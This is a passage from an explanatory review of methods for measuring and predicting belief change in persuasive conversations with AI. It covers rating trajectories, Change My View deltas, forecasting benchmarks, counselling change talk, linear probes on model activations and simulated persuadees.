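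The trajectory shapes come only from the 84 people who discussed social media. Moore and colleagues sorted them using k-means, which divides data into a number of groups the researcher chooses, in this case two. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending on average 0.039 closer to GPT-5's side, or about 4 points out of 100. The other 40 moved by 0.437 on average, or about 44 points. They shifted a long way early in the conversation, then moved partly back and settled.

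The average for all 84 people is about 23 points, roughly 20 points from either group's average. Reporting only that figure would describe a moderate change that few people may have made. However, k-means would have produced two groups even if people had ranged smoothly from unmoved to very moved. Moore and colleagues accept that the amount of movement largely determined the grouping and that they would need more data to identify finer differences in timing.

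People's first ratings probably also mattered. Of the 84 people, 54 first rated the proposition at 65 or higher, so GPT-5 argued against it with most of them. People with higher first ratings were more likely to be in the group that moved. Someone who starts at 95 can drop much further than someone who starts at 55, so being in that group doesn't necessarily mean a person is easy to persuade in general.

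Moore and colleagues also had a language model score GPT-5's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to the speaker's own authority. In the standard group, an increase of one standard deviation in appeals to authority corresponded to a delta about 10 points lower (p = 0.048). Scores for logic and emotion showed no clear relationship with the delta. Appeals to authority were also associated with less movement in the DebateGPT debates (p = 0.031). Among the 84 people who discussed social media, though, appeals to authority did not predict who moved, while people who received more emotional messages were more likely to have moved.

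These are correlations, and the persuader was reacting to the persuadee throughout. People may distrust a stranger who claims special knowledge, or GPT-5 may have resorted to claims of authority when its arguments weren't working, as persuaders in the donation dialogues seem to have turned to guilt once they sensed a refusal.

### Why a rating can differ from a belief

A persuadee who has just heard an AI argue against a theory can easily guess why they are being asked to rate it again, and may report the change they think the experimenter wants. Comparing them with people who had an unrelated conversation doesn't remove this problem, because those people get no comparable hint. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, used a better comparison in two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Some participants only read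 a statement that their claim was incorrect, which told them the "right" answer without giving reasons. Conversations with an AI reduced confidence in the claims more than this statement did, so guessing the desired answer can't be the whole explanation, although several minutes of argument could still put more pressure on a person than one sentence.

Politeness toward the persuader can also affect ratings. A person who has just had a friendly conversation may feel awkward about marking it as a failure, even though the ratings go to the researcher. Conceding may also be easier without a human opponent. In DebateGPT, people who thought they had debated an AI had 37 percent higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who thought they had debated a human. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have been more lenient toward a machine, but also that good arguments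 may have made them suspect their opponent was an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conspiracy ratings fell even when people perceived the AI as human, so leniency toward machines is not needed to explain that effect. The published materials for PersuasionTrace conflict about what participants knew. The appendix says that the researchers told them they would be talking to an AI system, but the printed instructions refer to "another participant".

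A wish to be consistent tends to make a delta too small. If Tom has just clicked 40, he may click 40 again to avoid looking easily led, even if his belief has changed. Guessing and politeness tend to make a delta too large, so a researcher can't correct for all three by subtracting a fixed amount.

Asking repeatedly can also change the answers. In the study *How peer conversations about HIV/AIDS media messages affect comprehension and beliefs*, young South African women rated seven beliefs before and after discussing a poster. Ratings rose for one belief the poster addressed and for one it did not. The researchers suggest that the women may have recognised the statements from the first questionnaire.

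PersuasionTrace asks its question six times, and Moore and colleagues warn that this may encourage people to settle on a stable answer. This could partly explain why 44 people barely moved and why the others levelled off. The control group answered the same repeated question, so it gives some idea of the effect of repeated asking when nobody is arguing about the proposition. It can't show how repeated asking changes a person's response to an argument. That would require a comparison group that hears the arguments but gives ratings only at the beginning and end.

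#### Answering a different question

People sometimes answer a different question from the one a researcher asks, often without noticing, which is called response substitution. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock studied it in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021), which Moore and colleagues cite. They found that when people were asked questions of the form "Does this information make you more or less supportive of the policy?", they often reported how much they supported the policy rather than how much the information had changed their support. If a researcher asked Tom whether hearing about the parking had made him more willing to take the shift, he might say "more willing" because he had been willing all along.

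Graham and Coppock propose a counterfactual format instead. The researcher asks for the person's present attitude and for what it would have been without the information, then subtracts the second from the first. Tom might put his agreement at 55 now and say it would have been 50 if Ruth had never mentioned the parking, an effect of 5 points. Asking for both levels makes it harder for him to report his level of agreement as if it were the change. This format greatly reduced the bias in Graham and Coppock's experiments.

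The format still requires Tom to imagine accurately what he would have thought. Goethals and Reckman's students misremembered even the opinions on busing they had actually held, and someone who makes the same mistake about an imagined opinion will report too little change. Nisbett and Wilson's objection also applies, because Tom may have only a plausible theory about how the parking affected his willingness.

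Ratings before and after a conversation are less prone to response substitution than the single question de Wynter and Yuan asked their listeners, because they don't ask directly about change. Those listeners may have said their position had changed when they meant that the debate was good. A similar substitution could still affect a rating given straight after a message. If a persuadee rates how impressive GPT-5's opening was instead of how far they now agree, their ratings will jump and then fall back as the impression fades, even though their opinion has hardly changed.

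### How long changes last, and whether people act on them

Kelman's account of compliance predicts that a rating changed only out of politeness should return to its earlier level once the conversation is over, so a later rating is more informative than one taken on the spot. Costello and colleagues contacted the participants of Study 1 again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in average belief in the conspiracy theories since the end of the conversation. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points (confidence interval about −2.2 to 2.3), so an average recovery of more than a couple of points is unlikely.

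Dropout can make an effect look more lasting than it is if the people who return to their old view are also the ones who skip the follow-up. Costello and colleagues checked this by assuming that the 14 percent who did not complete the follow-up had fully returned to their first rating, and the estimated effect was still 12.7 points. These figures, like the others from the manuscript, predate the correction, but Costello and colleagues also report in the corrected summary that the effect remained after two months. Only Study 1 had follow-ups, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the smaller of the two samples, which had 748 people after the correction.

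A changed rating that lasts is harder to attribute to politeness, and few people will remember the exact number they chose two months earlier. But they may remember that the AI talked them out of their theory and answer accordingly, so checking whether they behave differently is a better test.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared ratings with something closer to behaviour, mock social media posts written by the participants. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. Ratings moved substantially in both directions. Arguments against the theory made the posts much more favourable to the truth, but arguments for it had little effect on them.

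A researcher who saw only the ratings would conclude that the model could talk people into conspiracy theories about as readily as out of them. Perhaps some of the people who raised their ratings had not come to believe the theory. Or they may have believed it a little more but still thought it unwise to repeat in public. The posts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and writing a mock post has fewer consequences than writing a real one.

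There is little other evidence about action. Of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues combined, only one measured behaviour, which was answers in a quiz. The clearest evidence still comes from the donation dialogues, where more than a third of the persuadees who agreed to give then gave nothing. The gap between belief ratings and action may be smaller, because those persuadees made their promise to the persuader, whereas a belief rating goes to the researcher. Nobody has measured that gap with real choices for the trials described here.

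### What a model reading the transcript would have to match

With a belief trajectory, a researcher can check an inference at every turn. The model would read the conversation up to a given turn and estimate the persuadee's rating at that turn, and the researcher would compare the estimate with the rating the persuadee gave. The two trajectories below are invented, and each has a persuasion delta of 15.

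| | Before | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves early, then drifts back | 40 | 68 | 62 | 57 | 55 | 55 |
| Moves gradually | 40 | 43 | 47 | 51 | 54 | 55 |

A model that predicted a gradual rise for both people would get both deltas right. But its estimate for the first person would be 25 points too low after the first message, and it would then predict growing agreement while the person was having second thoughts. A persuader who relied on it would keep pressing when it might be better to ask what was wrong.

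The test would also need a demanding baseline. About half of the people who discussed social media hardly changed their ratings, so a program that knew their first rating and always predicted "no change" would do well on them without reading the conversation. Scoring only the level of belief would also reward general knowledge, because most people began by agreeing that social media are making people stupid. To be convincing, a model would have to predict the size, direction and timing of changes better than such guesses, for people and propositions it had not seen before.

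PersuasionTrace records the persuadee's rating after the persuader's message but before the persuadee replies. The reply is usually the best evidence of how the persuadee received the message, but part of the opinion in it may have formed after the rating. Researchers would have to decide whether to show the model the reply, and apply that choice consistently.

No published study appears to have scored a model's turn-by-turn reading of a transcript against ratings of this kind. Moore and colleagues used their trajectories for a different task, evaluating simulated persuadees. They have released their data, so other researchers could score a model's readings of the existing conversations without recruiting new participants.

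## Predicting from text and model activations whether someone was persuaded

Persuadees can rate their beliefs without having to act on them, so some researchers instead score predictions against something the persuadee did, such as publicly crediting the person who changed their mind, donating money or drinking less. Researchers can record these acts without interrupting the conversation, which lets them collect thousands of examples. They try to predict the act from the words of the transcript, or from the internal activity of a language model that has read it.

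### Deltas on Change My View

Much of this work uses Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post a view and award a delta to comments that change it. Posters must explain their view in at least 500 characters, engage with the people who challenge it, and, when they award a delta, say how and why the comment changed their mind.

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected about 20,600 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 for *Winning Arguments*. In their main test, a program was given two opening replies to the same post and had to pick the one that led to a delta. They paired each successful reply with the unsuccessful one in the same discussion that shared the most vocabulary with it, so that differences in subject would provide little help. The program was trained on 3,456 pairs and tested on 807 new ones.

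A program that only counted words picked the winning reply about 60 percent of the time, because longer replies tend to win. Comparing each reply's vocabulary with the original post's raised this to 65.1 percent. Winning replies repeated fewer of the poster's content words, perhaps because they brought in new considerations, but matched the poster more closely on function words such as "the". They also used calmer language and more links. Comparing vocabulary worked almost as well when the researchers cut both replies to the same length.

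The program in this test had to judge which of two arguments suited a particular person. Every poster gave somebody a delta, and the program saw nothing the poster wrote in response, so the test can't show whether a program can tell that someone has been persuaded.

Tan and colleagues' second test comes closer, because the program had to predict from the original post alone whether its author would change their view. On 1,529 new posts it reached an AUC of 0.54, so given one post whose author later awarded a delta and one whose author did not, it would pick out the first 54 percent of the time. In a pilot study, people who compared such posts in pairs did no better than guessing. Authors who changed their view tended to write more calmly and to use "I" more often and "we" less often. Words such as "help" and "please" were also associated with open-mindedness, and "nothing" and "wrong" with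 resistance. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) later combined evidence from the post and the reply by modelling how the reply interacts with the poster's reasoning.

Reply order and the length of the exchange also helped predict persuasion. Among posts with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. A challenger had almost no chance of earning one after five rounds of back-and-forth with the poster, so a long exchange on this forum suggests that the poster isn't being persuaded.

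### Language models as raters

Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, analyzed the same pairs with three language models. Each model read the original post and both replies, then rated each reply from one to five on eight qualities, such as how truthful it seemed, how likely people were to share it, and how interesting it would be if true. The researchers gave a random forest these ratings and an estimate of belief change based on an experiment with human readers. The forest combined the predictions of 300 decision trees to classify each reply as successful or unsuccessful.

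| Percentage correct | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model picks the more persuasive reply | 64.9 | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| A random forest uses the language model's ratings | 73.2 | 82.3 | 72.6 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 56.5 percent. The ratings for influence, interest and shareability helped the random forest most, while the truthfulness rating was among the least useful.

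The 82 percent is surprising, because Gemma 2 was the smallest of the three models and did little better than guessing when it had to choose a reply directly. Rating separate qualities may have brought out information that a direct choice did not use. But Gemma 2 rated both replies together, labelled as comment 1 and comment 2, and Hoang and colleagues do not report shuffling their order. If the winner always came first, any tendency to rate first comments differently would reveal which reply had won. Repeating the ratings with the order reversed would show whether this happened. The models may also have been trained on some of these discussions, since the dataset has been public since 2016.

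Even if the 82 percent holds up, it measures how well the method judges messages. The random forest did not use the poster's text, though the models were given the original post when they rated the replies. Neither the random forest nor the models were given the poster's response.

### A missing delta

A poster who gives no delta may not have been persuaded, but they may also have missed the reply, changed their mind later, or been unwilling to concede to a stranger in public. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) acknowledges that deltas probably understate partial, private and delayed changes.

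The strength of a missing delta as evidence that someone wasn't persuaded depends on how often persuaded people award one. In Tan and colleagues' data, about 70 percent of the posts that attracted a real discussion earned no delta. Suppose only persuaded posters award deltas, and half of them do. Of 100 posters, 30 would award a delta and another 30 would have changed their minds without awarding one, which is 43 percent of the 70 who gave none. If nine in ten persuaded posters award a delta, only about 5 percent of the 70 would have changed their minds. We can't tell from the forum's records which figure is closer to the truth.

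In the paired test, by contrast, a missing delta means that the poster changed their view but credited someone else. The losing reply may still have made them more open to changing it. As *Changing Views* (2019) points out, nobody can directly infer which chain of arguments persuaded a person unless the person says so. Even then, the poster may credit the wrong comment if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people are poor at knowing what influenced them.

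A delta that a poster does award is better evidence, because it comes with an explanation. But it can mean anything from the poster completely changing their mind to admitting that a challenger had a good point.

### Forecasting an outcome

Ruth may want to know how likely Tom is to take the shift while she can still do something about it. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on this kind of prediction with a benchmark called FortUne Dial. A model reads a conversation up to a random point and gives the probability of a given outcome. The eight tasks include predicting whether the person being persuaded in a *Persuasion for Good* dialogue donates, whether a petitioner wins in court and whether an online discussion ends in a personal attack.

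A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, of all the conversations it gives a 70 percent chance of ending in a donation, 70 percent do. A forecaster can easily be calibrated without distinguishing one persuadee from another. In the donation dialogues, 54 percent of persuadees gave something, so a program that predicted a 54 percent chance for every persuadee would be calibrated.

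The Brier score also rewards telling conversations apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, usually the average rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecaster / Brier score of the reference)

Suppose Ruth asks four neighbours to take a shift, and only Ann and Ben do. All the forecasts here are invented.

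| Forecaster | Ann (yes) | Ben (yes) | Cal (no) | Dee (no) | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

For the cautious forecaster, the calculation is (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.13. The cautious and certain forecasters are both wrong only about Cal, but that mistake raises the certain forecaster's score so much that Ruth would have done equally well by assuming a 50 percent chance for everyone.

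In Sicilia and colleagues' tests, the best model without special training was a 2023 version of GPT-4, with an average skill of 8.5 percent across the tasks. The researchers gave it the average rate for each kind of conversation and rescaled its forecasts using about 250 examples. Llama 2 70B reached 2.3 percent under the same conditions. With special training, a version of Llama 2 one-tenth that size had a Brier score 11 percent better than the 70B model's on the kinds of conversation it was trained on.

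These models are old, but poor scores do not necessarily mean poor inference. Many conversations ended well before anyone had decided, and even a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70 percent chance should expect a Brier score of 0.21.

GPT-4 also underestimated the chance of unpleasant outcomes, including refusals to donate, by about 11 percentage points on average, although its average error over all outcomes was only about 1 point. A persuader who relied on its forecasts would tend to be too hopeful about people like Tom. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences biased the model toward predicting harmony. They also say that a good forecast doesn't show that a model understands the speakers' mental states, because it could rely on superficial patterns that correlate with an outcome.

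Freeborn and colleagues applied this method to 3,051 posts from Change My View. Two Llama 3.1 models read each discussion up to a random point and rated from 1 to 10 how likely the poster was to change their opinion. The researchers converted these ratings into probabilities and rescaled them.

| | Brier score | Skill | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.238 | −0.030 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.236 | −0.022 | 0.765 |

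The negative skill scores mean that both models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of the average rate. Their F1 scores could still look respectable if deltas were common in the test. The Brier and skill scores together imply that either 64 or 36 percent of the cases ended in a delta. If it was 64 percent, a program that always predicted a delta would have an F1 of 0.78, as good as either model's.

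Freeborn and colleagues then had a language model label the replies with ten strategies and fitted a statistical model that combined these labels with the forecasts. Conceding a point had the largest positive coefficient (0.86), followed by showing empathy (0.39). Deflecting (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and using logic and evidence (−0.16) had negative coefficients. They report that adding the strategy labels improved the predictions, but give no Brier scores for the combined model.

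They connect these results with a theory of polarisation. People with different background beliefs can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, so a direct challenge may push them further apart, while a concession first establishes some common ground. The deltas are consistent with this account but don't test it, because nobody measured the posters' background beliefs. Challengers may also concede more readily to a poster who has already begun to yield.

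### Change talk and later behaviour

Counselling researchers have studied which remarks predict what a person will do weeks or months later. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing a behaviour such as drinking, instead of supplying arguments. The counsellor listens for change talk, which is anything the client says in favour of changing, and sustain talk, which is anything they say against it. Other remarks are neutral.

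Some coding schemes divide these statements further. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* describes one with six types of change talk: desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment. "I want to cut back on using marijuana" expresses desire, while "I swear I will never use marijuana" expresses commitment. Coders also rate each statement's strength from −5 to +5. A scheme in *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (2024) has a separate code for steps the client has already taken. Tom's remark that he has told his brother he can't do Saturdays any more would get this code, but "I'd love to help" would not.

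Many computer scientists use AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcripts. *PhilHumans* (2024) explains that the conversations come from professionally produced demonstration videos, which avoids sharing confidential sessions, and that therapists labelled what each client said. But the clients are actors, as *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) notes, so nobody can check whether they drank less afterwards. That paper also reports that clients who seem more receptive use a smaller share of sustain talk, but receptivity was judged from the same transcripts, which makes the result less informative.

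Results from real sessions are less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, the amount of change talk did not predict later behaviour, but its share of all change and sustain talk did. Clients who used more sustain talk had slightly worse outcomes. Counsellors who followed the method heard more of both kinds of talk, which may be why the amount of change talk predicts poorly on its own.

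In pooled results from six studies, a combined measure of clients' positive and negative statements had a correlation of only 0.12 with behaviour change, which accounts for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation. A counsellor could predict very little from this measure alone about whether a particular client would change.

Sustain talk seems to predict later behavior better than change talk does. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* found that sustain talk was more closely related than change talk to the later drinking of patients in Goa, India. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study by Baer and colleagues of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents. Statements that they couldn't or didn't want to change came up less than once every five minutes but strongly predicted less abstinence one and three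 months later, while commitment language did not predict abstinence.

Agreement may be less informative than resistance because clients have social reasons to say what a counsellor hopes to hear, whereas admitting that they are unwilling to change takes some candour. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, concluded from a preliminary meta-analysis that subtypes of change and sustain talk are not equally useful for predicting outcomes. A classifier that reports only "change talk" would therefore discard some of the evidence.

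Sustain talk is rare, so a classifier can miss it and still have high accuracy overall, as with resistance in the donation dialogues. *Multi-label Multi-task Deep Learning for Behavioral Coding* (2018) describes a collection of addiction counselling sessions with 37,937 neutral client statements and 4,665 examples of sustain talk. *A Change Talk Model for Abstinence* describes a classifier for conversations outside the clinic, in anonymous gamblers' online chat meetings.

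For language models, the *RECAP* study of Chinese text counselling offers only a rough comparison, because it doesn't show how well a model can pick out change talk. Its scores of 81 to 91 percent were for separating resistance from collaboration, a category that included both change talk and neutral remarks. Even with perfect labels, what clients say would still be only weakly linked to what they do.

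### What a linear probe reads

A language model may represent more about a conversation than its answers include. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from the model's internal activations. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to detect whether a persuadee had been persuaded, what personality they had and which strategy the persuader used.

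The language model, here Llama 3.2 3B, splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers that reflects both the token and its context. The researchers used the list h from the output of layer 26 because late layers gave the best results. To score a conversation up to a given turn, they used only what the model had processed by then.

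The probe turns h into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, such as "persuaded" and "not persuaded". Multiplying a row by h and adding the matching number from b gives a score for that answer. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 1.2 for "persuaded" and −0.3 for "not persuaded" become probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

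Training adjusts W and b to give the correct answers higher probabilities, while the language model stays unchanged. Because the probe only weighs and adds numbers, it can't do much computation of its own. If it succeeds, the information was already present in the activations in a fairly simple form.

GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each answer a probe could give, so the probes were not trained on any real person's beliefs. The persuasion probe classified persuasion as successful or unsuccessful. Five more probes each classified the persuadee as high or low on one trait, such as agreeableness or neuroticism, and another classified the persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility.

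The researchers tested the persuasion probe on 401 dialogues based on *Persuasion for Good*, where a donation counted as persuasion, and on 186 from the machine-written DailyPersuasion. They considered failures too scarce in both collections, so they had GPT-4.1 write more. This weakens the link to real donations. It also means a probe could score well on the donation dialogues partly by detecting which failures GPT-4.1 wrote. The published sample sizes don't separate those failures from the ones in human dialogues.

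#### Probes compared with prompting

The alternative to a probe is prompting, which means asking the language model the question in words. In detecting persuasion, the probe and the prompted Llama model reached nearly the same best performance, at about the same turn in the conversation. For personality, the probe came closest to people's questionnaire answers on extraversion but did worse than prompting on conscientiousness.

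The probe did better than prompting at identifying strategies, but both were scored against labels from another language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on strategies (kappa = 0.33), so matching a model's labels is weak evidence of accuracy.

The probe's clearest advantage is speed. If a system is already running the language model, its activations are available with almost no extra computation, and the probe can score every turn or even every word. Prompting requires a new run each time. Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the probes only with small models, so their results don't show that a probe matches a leading model's answers.

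In a separate check, the probe classified 95 percent of whole DailyPersuasion conversations correctly, with or without the last turn. But always answering "persuaded" would have done about as well, because the published figures imply that more than 90 percent of these conversations were successes. The test on single remarks by persuadees was better balanced, and the probe matched GPT-4o's labels 91 percent of the time.

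#### Finding the turn

The researchers applied the probe after every turn and tracked its probability to look for the moment of persuasion. In one donation dialogue, the probability dropped sharply when the persuadee said, "I just can't see doing that", and explained that they chose their own charities.

They also measured, turn by turn, how well the probe separated successes from failures across all the dialogues. In the donation dialogues it did best on the persuadee's remarks in turns 8, 10 and 12, around the middle of a typical conversation. In DailyPersuasion it did poorly until near the end, then separated the two groups perfectly at the second-last turn. They also had GPT-4.1 find where each persuadee gave way in samples of successful and failed dialogues, and its answers showed a similar pattern. The first author checked about 25 of these answers for each collection and disagreed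 with 4 of 26 for the donation dialogues and none for DailyPersuasion.

These methods locate the turn at which a persuadee announces a decision. The persuadee may have been convinced several turns earlier, or may announce a decision they don't mean. Testing when the belief changed would require ratings taken during the conversation, such as those from PersuasionTrace.

Later text could also worsen the probe's predictions. In the donation dialogues, its performance fell again after the middle of the conversation, when people who had already agreed moved on to practical details and goodbyes.

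#### State or tone?

In the conversation that ended in refusal, the probe's probability of persuasion rose when the two people wished each other a good day after the refusal. Jaipersaud and colleagues accept that the probe had confused friendliness with persuasion. The same confusion may affect the personality probes. In a dialogue that ended in a donation, the agreeableness score fell when the persuadee merely asked for more information. Very low agreeableness scores or very high neuroticism scores in turns 3 to 5 often flagged people who would refuse, but the probes may have been detecting irritation with the request rather than a lasting trait.

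Some evidence suggests that the persuasion probe responds to more than general warmth. It was more likely to classify a remark as persuaded if human annotators had labelled it as agreement to donate, and less likely if they had labelled it as refusal. Deleting "no" or "not" from a refusal strongly raised the probability it assigned to persuasion. But these results show only that the probe reacts to what a persuadee openly says.

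The language model computes its activations entirely from the text, so what Tom keeps to himself can affect h only if it affects what he or Ruth says. At best, a probe recovers the model's inference about Tom. That inference could still be valuable if it drew on faint signs that most readers miss.

Researchers could check whether the probe detects the decision or only the tone by changing the tone and keeping the decision fixed. They would rewrite each refusal to sound warm and each acceptance to sound curt, then see whether the probe still predicted the decision. They could also train a sentiment classifier on the same dialogues. If it predicted donations equally well, there would be no reason to think the probe detects more than sentiment.

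A stricter control would compare people who gave the same answer but acted differently. The labelled donation dialogues make this possible, because 88 persuadees agreed to donate but gave nothing, while 126 kept their promise in full. Researchers could cut each of these transcripts just after the promise and test whether the probe gave higher scores to the people who kept it. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the probe had detected the promise but not whether the person would keep it. An AUC clearly above 0.5 would be much better evidence that the probe had detected an intention behind the words, particularly if the sentiment classifier could not match it.

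## Simulated persuadees, and persuaders that act on inferred states

When a persuadee promises to donate and then gives nothing, nobody can check what they intended when they promised. If a program plays the persuadee, researchers can check, because they can store its beliefs as numbers and read them at any turn. A simulated persuadee also costs little to run, so a developer can hold the thousands of conversations needed to compare persuaders or train one.

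Researchers can also rewind a simulated conversation. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) describes Cog-Sim, a simulator that saves the simulated person's state before each turn so that researchers can try several replies from the same moment. If Tom were a simulation, Ruth could ask about his children, then go back and mention the parking instead. Apart from chance variation in the program's replies, the difference between the two outcomes would be the effect of her choice on Tom himself, whereas a randomised experiment with people gives only average effects.

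However, the rules of Cog-Sim determine in advance what can change the simulated person's mind. The program sorts remarks into attempts to influence, requests for information and social talk, and only attempts to influence can alter the person's beliefs, desires and intentions. If Ruth asked the real Tom why he was hesitating, he might think of a new objection, but her question couldn't change a simulated Tom's state. Researchers can read a simulated state exactly, but the rules limit how realistic it is.

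### A persuadee built from linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues built a simulated persuadee for PersuasionTrace, the system they used to collect people's ratings after every message. The simulated persuadee stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link statements. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it.

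Moore and colleagues made networks for 27 propositions, with an average of 3.45 related beliefs each. For each proposition, one language model listed four beliefs that might explain why people disagree about it and drew the network's arrows. Another model estimated how likely a randomly chosen American adult is to hold each combination of these beliefs. The researchers calculated the probability tables from these estimates and dropped negligible or inconsistent links.

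In the network for "Social media are making people stupid", one belief is that constant use of feeds shortens attention spans. It supports the belief that short attention spans and misinformation impair people's thinking, which supports the proposition. A persuader who weakens the first belief therefore also weakens agreement with the proposition. Language models supplied these links, so the network may not match how people's own beliefs are connected.

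At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into at most five claims. It scores each claim from 0 to 1 on how much it supports the persuader's goal (p) and how relevant it is to each belief (r). It also rates the claim's use of logic, emotion and the speaker's authority. Each simulated persuadee is susceptible to one of these three styles.

The program then updates the network. For each claim and each belief it concerns, it calculates

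f = (φ / 3) × r

u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

LR = 1 + f × u if u is positive, or 1 / (1 + f × |u|) if u is negative

Here φ is the claim's force, weighted by its rhetorical style. Moore and colleagues' appendix gives no formula for φ. LR is a likelihood ratio that equals 1 if u is zero. For every combination in which the belief is true, the program multiplies the probability by LR. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

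Suppose the proposition is "I should take the Saturday shift" and the only related belief is "The shift would leave me enough time with the children". The simulated Tom gives this belief a probability of 0.4. He agrees with the proposition with probability 0.6 if the belief is true and 0.2 if it is false. Ruth tells him he would be home by half past eleven. With invented scores of p = 0.9, r = 0.8 and φ = 1.5, f is 0.4, u is 0.8 and LR is 1.32.

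| Enough time? | Take the shift? | Before | Multiplied by | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 1.32 | 0.317 | 0.281 |
| Yes | No | 0.16 | 1.32 | 0.211 | 0.187 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| No | No | 0.48 | 1 | 0.480 | 0.426 |

The products add up to 1.128, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Tom's belief that he would have enough time rises from 0.40 to 0.47, and his agreement with the proposition rises from 0.36 to 0.39. Agreement rises less because Ruth's claim affects it only through that belief.

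Finally, a language model writes Tom's reply from the updated probabilities, the conversation and the list of claims. Its instructions are to openly acknowledge any style of argument that works on Tom and to openly push back against styles that don't. The simulated Tom is therefore probably easier to read than the real one, who may keep both reactions to himself.

The update rule also leaves out reactance. A claim that scores as helpful to the persuader can only move this belief in the persuader's favour, so Ruth could never make the simulated Tom more opposed by pressing him too hard. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not aim to model trust within a relationship, threats to a person's identity or influence by the peripheral route.

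### How the network compares with people and prompted models

Moore and colleagues compared the network with two simpler simulators. The first was a language model instructed to reply as the persuadee and report its agreement. The second also received the related beliefs and their links, but did not use the update rule. Beliefs are scored from 0 to 1, so 0.076 is 7.6 points out of 100.

| Test | Network | Plain prompt | Prompt with related beliefs | People |
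|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness according to GPT-5.4 (0–100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only restates the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | Not tested |
| Gap between movement when argued for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | Not tested |
| Error in reproducing people's belief changes | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |

A language model judged human-likeness after reading each conversation and the persuadee's belief ratings. Similar averages for the network and for people don't show that the judge couldn't tell them apart, let alone that a person couldn't. The human sample is also unclear, because it supposedly consisted of 50 conversations but came from a group of only 32 people, each of whom took part in one.

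In the second test, a deliberately poor persuader wrote "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition, at every turn. Both prompted models' agreement shifted more on average with this persuader than with GPT-5. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plainly prompted model's agreement rose from 3 to 92 out of 100, although it had barely changed when GPT-5 argued. Moore and colleagues describe the persuader here as opposing censorship, so the model seems to have moved in the wrong direction, which the test would still count as movement because it ignores direction.

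The network did better partly because of its design. The force of a claim depends on its rhetorical ratings, and the instructions for rating logic exclude bare assertions, so a restated proposition should have little force. Nobody tried the poor persuader on people, so the test shows that the prompted models behave oddly, but not how much a person's view would change.

The third test checked whether a simulator was easier to persuade in one direction than the other. When the model with related beliefs started out strongly opposed to restoring felons' right to vote, GPT-5 raised its agreement from 0.01 to 0.93. When the model started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against the proposition, its agreement did not change.

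These faults affect which persuader looks best. Moore and colleagues had five leading models and the poor persuader try to convince each simulator. The poor persuader ranked second of six with the plainly prompted model, first with the model that had related beliefs, and last with the network. A developer who relied on either prompted model could conclude that repeating a claim works better than arguing for it. The network's ranking is more plausible, but people did not face the same six persuaders, so nobody knows whether it is correct.

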